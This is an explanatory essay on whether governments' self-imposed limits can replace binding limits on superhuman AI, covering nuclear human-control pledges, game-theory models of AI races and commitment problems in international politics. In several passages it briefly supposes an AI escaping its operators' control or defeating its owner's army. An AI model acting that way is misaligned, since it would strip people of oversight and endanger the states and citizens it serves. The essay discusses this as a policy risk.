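# Can Self-Restraint by Governments and Elites Replace Binding Limits on Superhuman AI?

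## What is claimed, and how does a self-imposed limit differ from a binding one?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of early December 2026, nobody has announced such a system, but several companies are trying to build one. A government that controlled it could gain a great deal of power over other states and its own citizens. Statutes, courts, treaties, and rivals who can retaliate normally limit how governments use power. Those limits might not work against a government with superhuman AI, which would leave only the limits that the government, or the small group running it, chose to observe.

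This worry leads to a pessimistic claim. Its strongest version is that if no outsider can enforce limits on powerful actors, they will use superhuman AI under only the limits they choose for themselves, and will drop even those once the limits work against their interests.

The claim predicts that the only limits on superhuman AI will be self-imposed, and judges that such limits are not enough. A self-imposed limit is one that an actor sets for itself and can drop without a penalty from anyone else. People tend to accept or reject the prediction and the judgment together, but either can be true without the other. A government might face no outside enforcement and still hold back for decades out of habit, fear or conviction. Or its own promises might be too weak to restrain it, but this would never be discovered because rivals and courts kept their power to punish it.

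Part of the prediction is true by definition, because if nobody can enforce a limit on a government, any limit it observes is one it has chosen. Whether enforcement will disappear, and for whom, is open to dispute. States also break treaties, abandon them and leave them unenforced, so a fair evaluation compares self-imposed limits with binding ones as they work in practice.

### What superhuman AI would be, and how near it is

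Writers use several names for these systems. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "powerful AI" for systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks, and note that several American developers are explicitly aiming for them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, from superintelligence, which might be as far ahead of people as people are of "frogs or fieldmice." Superhuman AI, as defined above, starts well below that level of superintelligence. The lower threshold is the one that matters for politics, because AI systems can copy themselves, and a very large number of excellent strategists, engineers and hackers would already be a formidable asset.

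The greatest prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a move from anarchy, in which states have no authority above them, to hierarchy. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that such a lead is possible, because its holder would have to limit retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. The claim about self-imposed limits is strongest if the lead is attainable, because no rival could then punish the holder. A smaller lead would leave rivals some power to do so.

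Forecasts of the time until superhuman AI arrives shortened sharply in autumn 2026. The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that it completes half the time. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially in the new version, which adds much longer tasks. Models' judgment lags behind. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Earlier in November, METR's *Independent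 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had put progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, at about twice its historical pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Largely because of that assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November 10 forecast from the AI Futures Project, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research is evidence only about automating AI research, and that a shortage of data from other fields could still hold up everything else. This is a good objection, and it leaves the date very uncertain. The question of limits is no less pressing, though, because a state that already has the lead can decline any limit that others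 propose.

### Who can lift the limit?

Limits on a government range from a leader's private resolve to a treaty with inspectors. Sorting these limits by who can lift them helps distinguish self-imposed limits from binding ones.

| Limit | Who can lift it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Private intention | The leader, silently | Conscience, habit |
| Public pledge | The leader, by word or deed | Embarrassment, lost trust |
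| Internal directive | The official who issued it, or a superior | Procedure, reluctant staff |
| Domestic statute | The legislature | A vote, and courts if they will hear a case |
| Treaty without inspection | The state, by withdrawing or by cheating unseen | A legal duty, and protest if others find out |
| Treaty with inspection and penalties | The state, at a price that others set | Detection and punishment |

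A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons can serve as an example, because governments have already taken several of these steps.

A self-imposed limit could begin as a private intention. In the United States, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, and *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) notes that nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully prevent their use after the order. Suppose a president privately resolves never to hand that decision to a machine. No rival can observe the resolution, and the president can abandon it without anyone noticing.

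Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements in favor of human control from seven nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. The statements differ in scope. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." The American posture review of 2022 had gone further, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision. (A person in the loop must authorize each engagement, while a person "on the loop" can stop one but does not have to approve it.) Under the narrower 2024 wording, an AI system could judge whether missiles were on their way, draw up the president's options and recommend one, and the president's approval would still count as human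 control.

A directive turns policy into orders for officials. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A directive binds the issuer's subordinates, but the issuer or a successor can rewrite it.

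When a limit is set by statute, a different institution holds the power to lift it. Congress has gone part of the way toward such a limit on AI in nuclear decisions. Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but it attaches no penalty. A stronger bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, but AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it left out a proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. *Important Asia Provisions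 in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the annual defense bill had passed the full House but only the committee stage in the Senate, so the prohibition was not yet law.

No treaty on the subject exists, with or without inspection, and the Arms Control Association's fact sheet reports no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce the principle. Washington and Beijing could turn the 2024 sentence into a legal duty through a short treaty without inspection, but it would bind only the states that joined. On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear powers had boycotted the conference.

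Inspection and penalties would be much harder to arrange. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check this ban they would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system. Any state would be extremely reluctant to show these to a rival, and the operator could change the software after the inspectors left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts that such agreements are difficult to verify and proposes managing the risk through self-imposed limits. So a serious policy journal has already published an argument for replacing a binding limit with self-restraint, at least for this ban.

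### Legally binding and enforced are different things

A limit is legally binding if it creates a duty in law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Enforcement means detecting a breach and punishing it, and the enforcer can be a court, a coalition, a rival or a domestic institution. A treaty without inspection may be binding even if nobody can tell whether the parties obey it. A threat can also enforce a limit that no court would recognize. The UN Charter forbids one nuclear power to attack another, but that ban is enforced mainly by the threat of retaliation.

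A binding limit, for the purpose of the claim, is one set by law or agreement that an actor cannot drop alone without others imposing consequences. Whether a limit is binding therefore depends on who counts as the actor. An American statute against AI launch would bind the president, who cannot repeal it. To China, the same statute would be a self-imposed limit, because the United States could repeal it without China's consent. Domestic law can thus be binding within a country and self-imposed between countries. An argument about "governments" that ignores this will either overstate how far domestic law binds a country or understate how far it binds that country's leaders.

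The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, observes that national governments can set and enforce rules at home, but no body plays an equivalent role internationally. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them, and those five include the states most likely to need restraining. Carlsmith doubts that the world should want a true enforcer, because a body with a global monopoly on force would bring its own dangers. Treaties, inspection agencies, export controls and mutual nuclear deterrence fill some of the gap, but they work only as far as states choose to take part or fear what other states will do.

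### Limits on building and limits on use

Some limits apply to building superhuman AI and others to using it. Carlsmith writes about limits on building it, which he calls capability restraint. This means slowing or stopping development so that safety research has time to catch up. A developer can do this alone, by using any lead it has to work on safety or by dropping out of the race, but its rivals may carry on. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on collective restraint. Whether a developer that holds back loses out to competitors is a separate dispute. Patell and Guest write about restraint in using AI. They imagine a United States that already has AI able to overwhelm its adversaries by default, and that decides not to threaten their survival with it.

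The claim about self-imposed limits is mainly about use, which is harder to limit than development. Frontier development depends, as Carlsmith notes, on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which outsiders can watch and put pressure on. Once a system exists, its owner can switch it from medical research to cyberattack without buying more chips. A limit on building has to hold only until someone builds the system, after which a limit on use has to hold every day. The two limits are still linked, because a state that never acquires the capability doesn't need to promise not to abuse it.

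### Three tests of a substitute

A self-imposed limit can replace a binding one only if the actor keeps it when tempted to break it, new leaders keep it too, and others can see whether they are keeping it.

The temptation to break a self-imposed limit grows with power. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a state's behavior today, or the penalty it would face today for breaking its word, may be a poor guide to what it will do once AI has freed it from most outside constraints. If AI brings enormous economic growth, even a financial penalty that looks ruinous now could become trivial. The pledge to keep nuclear launch under human control has not yet faced a hard test of this kind. In peacetime, leaders give up almost nothing by keeping it, since they have their own reasons not to let a machine control such weapons. The hard test would come when a state feared that a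 first strike could destroy its leadership before anyone could order a reply. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep the pledge in that situation. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

Leaders also leave office, and those who stay can change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem," and add that rivals may expect a government's aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. The nuclear example shows that a pledge can outlast the government that made it. The Biden administration promised a human in the loop in 2022, and the Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, adding "in all cases." But this is only one handover, and keeping the promise required little sacrifice.

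Outsiders cannot easily tell whether governments are keeping their nuclear pledges. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about national positions and about what "human control" and "human-in-the-loop" mean. Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards, which would give outsiders something definite to check. For now, a government that kept the ban would have no accepted way to prove it, and a rival planning for the worst would have to assume that it might be breaking the ban.

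## Does competition punish the state that holds back?

A government that cannot check whether its rivals are holding back may decide that holding back is too dangerous. The most common argument against self-restraint starts from this fear. In this argument, whoever builds superhuman AI first will gain a large advantage, and a state that takes time for safety work may lose to one that skips it. Every government can see this, so each skips some of the work, and all of them end up running a risk that none of them wanted. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's statement that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button" in order to disagree with it.

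Whether this conclusion follows depends on how much the winner gains, how bad an accident would be, and who it would harm. Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models to find out.

### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution always reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad as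 a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. Disaster is more likely at this equilibrium when enmity is higher and, in most cases, when there are more teams. If five teams compete at full enmity, μ is 2, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster in the model is 60%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 20%. With only two teams, it is zero even at full enmity.

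The surprising result concerns information. Take the two teams again. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if all capabilities are public it is 42%. A team that knows nothing has to weigh a small average gain from cutting corners against a definite extra risk. A leader that can see its rival close behind knows exactly how much caution it can afford. In the public case the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so at full enmity a team that is ahead by 0.1 takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. (When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information.)

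This supports secrecy only if teams choose their safety level once and never react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. In its model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness therefore helps when each side can respond to the other's moves, but is dangerous when it only shows a leader how close the runner-up is.

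### What pausing and racing pay

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that restriction. Two states each choose to race or to pause for the sake of maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win, though its chances are lower if the other races. Four quantities determine what each choice is worth:

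- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- The cost of loss of control, C, measures how bad an uncontrolled AI would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states pay it, whichever of them built the system.
- Uncertainty covers doubts about whether and how anyone can build superhuman AI. When it is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

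The model by Roussel and colleagues assumes that a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys did not cover how much of the danger comes from racing, so 15% is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. The model also assumes that a state that pauses and wins runs no risk, which favors pausing.

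The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in. Both states race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, and each state does whatever it expects the other to do. In Subversion, a frontrunner with a comfortable lead pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

A simplified example shows how most of these worlds arise. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Roussel and colleagues. Two states are equally capable. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. A racer's win brings catastrophe 15% of the time, which reduces the value of the outcome by C for both states. If only one state races, it wins 80% of the time.

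| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival pauses | Your payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| Race | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

When both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. When both race, each still wins half the time, but only 85% of those wins are safe, so the expected payoff falls to 0.425. The chance of catastrophe is then 15%. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time and wins safely 68% of the time, which leaves a 12% chance of catastrophe. The state that paused wins the other 20% of the time and shares that 12% risk.

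If its rival pauses, a state does better by racing when 0.68 − 0.12C > 0.5, or C < 1.5. If its rival races, it does better by racing when 0.425 − 0.15C > 0.2 − 0.12C, or C < 7.5. The two states therefore face a different game depending on whether C is below 1.5, between 1.5 and 7.5, or above 7.5.

| Cost of catastrophe | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | The game |
|---|---|---|---|
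| C = 1 | 0.50 or 0.56 | 0.08 or 0.275 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C = 4 | 0.50 or 0.20 | −0.28 or −0.175 | Trust dilemma |
| C = 10 | 0.50 or −0.52 | −1.00 or −1.075 | Pausing always pays |

Below 1.5, racing is dominant, meaning each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both states would still prefer a mutual pause, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause is worthless unless someone can punish a breach. Between 1.5 and 7.5, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Above 7.5, pausing is dominant, and a state would pause even if its rival kept racing.

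Competition punishes a state that holds back alone, but the penalty, 0.225 − 0.03C, shrinks as the danger, C, grows and reaches zero at C = 7.5.

Roussel and colleagues' own formulas give similar results. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), the trust dilemma holds for values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9. States become more willing to pause when victory is less certain or less valuable. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the limits to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can count on winning by sprinting. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

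Unequal states behave differently. If the gap is 0.3 and uncertainty is 0.1, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, since it would still win about 82% of the time. The laggard keeps racing until C passes roughly 3.9. This fits the main finding of a behavioral experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A leading state may therefore lose little by holding back, yet fail to get the same restraint from a state that is behind.

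### Shared danger and harm to others

Self-interest can produce restraint without an enforcer, but only if leaders believe that the danger is large and that they would suffer from it too. Loss of control meets the second condition, because an AI that escaped its American operators would threaten Americans as well as Chinese. No state gains when a rival loses control, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so even competitors have a reason to share what they learn about safety. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

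Deliberate use differs from an accident because the user gains while the victim bears the harm. Suppose, in the same illustration, that accidents cannot happen but any winner has a 15% chance of turning its AI on the loser. The victim loses C and the attacker loses nothing. The odds of winning stay the same, so racing still raises a state's chance of victory by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does. Since 15% of defeats lead to an attack, racing also cuts its chance of being attacked by 4.5 points. Racing now beats pausing by 0.3 + 0.045C, so a larger C gives states more reason to race, whereas with accidents it made them more willing to pause.

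Once one state has won, C no longer affects its decision. The winner might still hold back out of conscience, habit or fear of retaliation, but nothing in these models would make it do so. A government might avoid some uses of AI to protect itself, such as engineering a pathogen that could spread back to the country that released it. It has no such reason to avoid using AI to disarm a rival or watch its own citizens. The models therefore support self-imposed limits on reckless development much better than limits on domination.

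### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superhuman AI will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

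If the technology could cancel out a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because the data centers would be too large to hide. Losing control of the system would also do the most harm in this case, since a system able to defeat the armies of great powers could defeat its owner's army too. Such a loss would be more likely too, because only very rapid progress could give one state such a lead, and that would leave little time to develop methods of control. The few people in charge of the system would gain the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so a state that raced to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship could become a dictatorship itself.

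Katzke and Futerman conclude that these dangers put states in a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both show restraint and 1 for each if both race. The larger this difference, the less a state must trust its rival to justify restraint. The same is true in the earlier illustration, where a state should pause at a C of 2 only if it thinks its rival is at least 73% likely to pause, but at a C of 4 a likelihood of 26% is enough. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement, because the prospect of war might deter cheating. But the threat of attack by a rival is a form of outside enforcement, so this part of their argument does not support pure self-restraint.

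They also describe a case in which a rational state races anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superhuman AI and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers both outcomes equally bad. Building is then the safer choice for the United States, despite the risk to everyone. Restraint becomes preferable only if the chance that China builds falls below 10%, and American self-restraint alone may not lower it that far.

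The size of the danger also matters in other models, but the turning point differs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries are more likely to speed up when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. In the simpler model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a trust dilemma begins at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma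 into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make a state demand more assurance.

The strongest opposing result applies to races that have already begun. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) takes the rival's acceleration as given. A state that waits is then defeated if the rival's system works and ruined if it fails. The state would share in the ruin whichever side caused it, so that harm cancels out when the state compares deploying with waiting. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational states deploy systems even though they expect to be worse off. A greater potential catastrophe enlarges this region because it lowers the value of deployment without giving either side a reason to wait. Tan expects that even a smaller disaster, a "warning shot," would not stop the race.

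The same thing happens in the illustration if a lone racer is certain to win. A state facing a racing rival then gets −0.15C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing, so racing is better however large C is. Mutual pausing remains stable if C is above about 2.3, but only while each state expects the other to pause. Tan proposes that developers be liable for unsafe deployment and that the winner's prize be shared. Both are binding limits, because somebody would have to collect the damages and distribute the prize.

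Fudenberg and Koh also study a race in progress, but their result is more hopeful. Their firms share a risk of disaster whenever the leader's AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At middling risk, both racing and "pacing" are possible, and at high risk only pacing is. Pacing means the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The main difference from Tan's model is that this race has no finish line. Each firm keeps earning profits that depend on its relative position, and can answer a rival's sprint with one of its own. The prospects for restraint during a race therefore depend heavily on whether a decisive strategic advantage is attainable, because if it is, a state that lets its rival win may never get the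 chance to respond.

### Are the United States and China racing?

If Tan is right, it matters a great deal whether a race is under way. American leaders often talk as if one is. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Washington also hardly acts as if it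 were in a winner-takes-all contest. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on chips that could help China win, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), however, collects statements in which Chinese leaders describe AI as a strategic contest. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called for mastery of advanced chips and foundational software. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Abiri also warns that internal debates in Beijing are opaque, so outsiders must infer intentions from public statements and rule changes. The evidence shows a general contest for technological leadership, in which at least one Chinese company is openly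 aiming for superintelligence, but not a Chinese state project to get there first at any cost.

Talk of a race could still start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is doing so. In a trust dilemma this would be rational, since each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Such talk can also weaken limits at home. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has secured its lead. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation," not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI and Google cited international competition in arguing against a patchwork of state laws. China has also relaxed rules to speed development, but more narrowly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a plan for blanket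 licensing but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri argues that neither country wants a binding international limit that might hold it back more than its rival. The only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, was to meet again.

These examples show that officials and companies use the race as an argument against regulation, but not how often that argument succeeds. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters cited competition from China, but Congress did not enact it. Companies' positions can also change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. In September 2026, he called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival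 companies voiced support.

### The case for keeping the lead

Advocates of racing can accept that a mutual pause would be best and still reject a unilateral one. After a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." This argument is correct in a trust dilemma, where pausing helps a state if it persuades the other side to pause, and otherwise leaves it worse off than if it had raced.

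Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would give the leader time it could spend on safety at the critical moment, and that the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by AI and security experts, addresses whether the race itself is more dangerous than the ambiguous period before the technology arrives. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that speeding up could make the strategic balance more stable.

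Rendall and colleagues object that for Aschenbrenner's plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then get China to accept its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about whether superintelligent systems would pursue the goals people intend. Most importantly, the plan still relies on self-restraint, because the leader would later have to choose to slow down and use its lead for safety.

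It is also unclear whether a lead would last long enough to matter. Abiri reports that on one popular comparison of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies attracted about twelve times as much private investment in 2024. If leads are this short, a state loses little by holding back for a few months and gains little by racing. But ordinary product competition may be a poor guide to the final stage of AI development. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and a state that held back then would lose far more.

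### Where the models are too simple

Nearly all of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by arguing that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent, but they expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, as the 2013 model also suggests. A pause among many developers also depends on the least cautious of them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs could not compete with the leading companies today, but cheaper computing would allow more of them to.

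The models also treat each state as a single person with a single set of interests, but the people in a government gain and lose different things. An American president faces elections every four years, and may care more about the next one than about a catastrophe in ten years' time. The chip exports suggest that commercial interests can outweigh strategic ones. The interests of a small ruling group differ even more from the country's. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power among the harms of racing, and it does harm the country, but the people who would hold that power might see it as a reason to race. A commenter on the forum post observes that getting superhuman AI quickly could also let a leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way has a lower C than the country does, and will race in situations where the country would be better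 off pausing.

Finally, the models assume that everyone knows the payoffs and agrees on them. In practice, leaders can act only on what they believe about C. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the open letters of 2023, the Bletchley summit, the new AI safety institutes, and President Biden's executive order on AI. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The trend is less steady than the paper suggests. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on taking office in 2025, calling its requirements onerous.

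Small differences in leaders' estimates can have large effects. If leaders in the illustration think racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the trust dilemma begins only when C reaches 6.5, and pausing becomes dominant only at 27.5. Disagreement between the two governments about C can also prevent a mutual pause. If one leader puts C at 1 and the other at 4, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but does better to race as well.

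## Can a state credibly promise not to use an overwhelming advantage?

States race largely because they fear what the winner will do. A state that expected to lead in superhuman AI could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use the lead against them. If they believed the promise, they would expect to lose less by coming second and have less reason to attack the leader's data centers before it built the AI. The promise would have to be a credible commitment, meaning that rivals expect the state to keep it, either because keeping it will still be in the state's interest or because breaking it will be impossible.

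The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, saw that giving up choices can be a source of strength. Patell and Guest quote his line that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ..." An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. To make a promise of restraint believable, a state must instead give up its ability to use its advantage.

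### Why a stronger state's promises lose value

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other because they exaggerate or hide their strength to get better terms. Even governments that understand each other perfectly can fail because of the commitment problem, which arises when one of them would later have a reason to break the settlement and nobody could stop it.

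Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate the commitment problem. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The threat of later retaliation often keeps people honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't deter the gunslingers because the victim would be dead.

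The same problem arises when one state is about to grow much stronger. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states would prefer a guarantee of good behavior to a war, yet both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. Before the First World War, Austria and Germany feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not, Fearon writes, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing. Austria and Germany did not have to expect an invasion to feel this pressure. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. (He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.)

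Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in power must be. Two states divide something valuable in each period, and either can fight for all of it. War destroys a fraction d of the value. One state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the other state prefers to attack now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

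Suppose war would destroy 20% of the value of what two states are disputing, and the rising state has a 40% chance of winning today. Its rival can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting now. If the rising state's chance grows to 50%, it can demand the 0.40 that it would expect from a war. That leaves its rival 0.60, so the rival waits. If the chance grows to 90%, the demand rises to 0.72 and the rival's share falls to 0.28, so the rival attacks first. In this example, the rival does better by attacking first if the rising state's chance of winning would suddenly grow by more than 25 percentage points.

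The prospect of a very destructive war ought to prevent this. If war would destroy half the value, this would require Δ to exceed 1, which is impossible. But this protection exists only because the rising state would also suffer in a war and so limits its demands. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could win with almost no risk or damage to itself, so it could demand nearly everything, and its rival would have very little to gain by waiting.

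Better information does not solve the problem either. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s. Powell notes that as the uncertainty lifted, Britain became more willing to fight because it concluded that it would not accept what he wanted. Openness about a country's plans reassures its rivals only if they do not find those plans threatening. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the greater danger.

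### Why a winner might accept limits

Powerful states have sometimes limited themselves anyway. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A winner at the height of its power can use that power for immediate gains, or to build institutions that will still favor it once its lead has shrunk. Weaker states have little reason to support those institutions unless they gain some protection from domination, so the winner accepts limits on how it uses its power in exchange for their lasting cooperation. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. His main example is the United States after 1945, which worked through alliances and economic institutions that gave its partners a say. Its open political system also let them see and influence how it made decisions.

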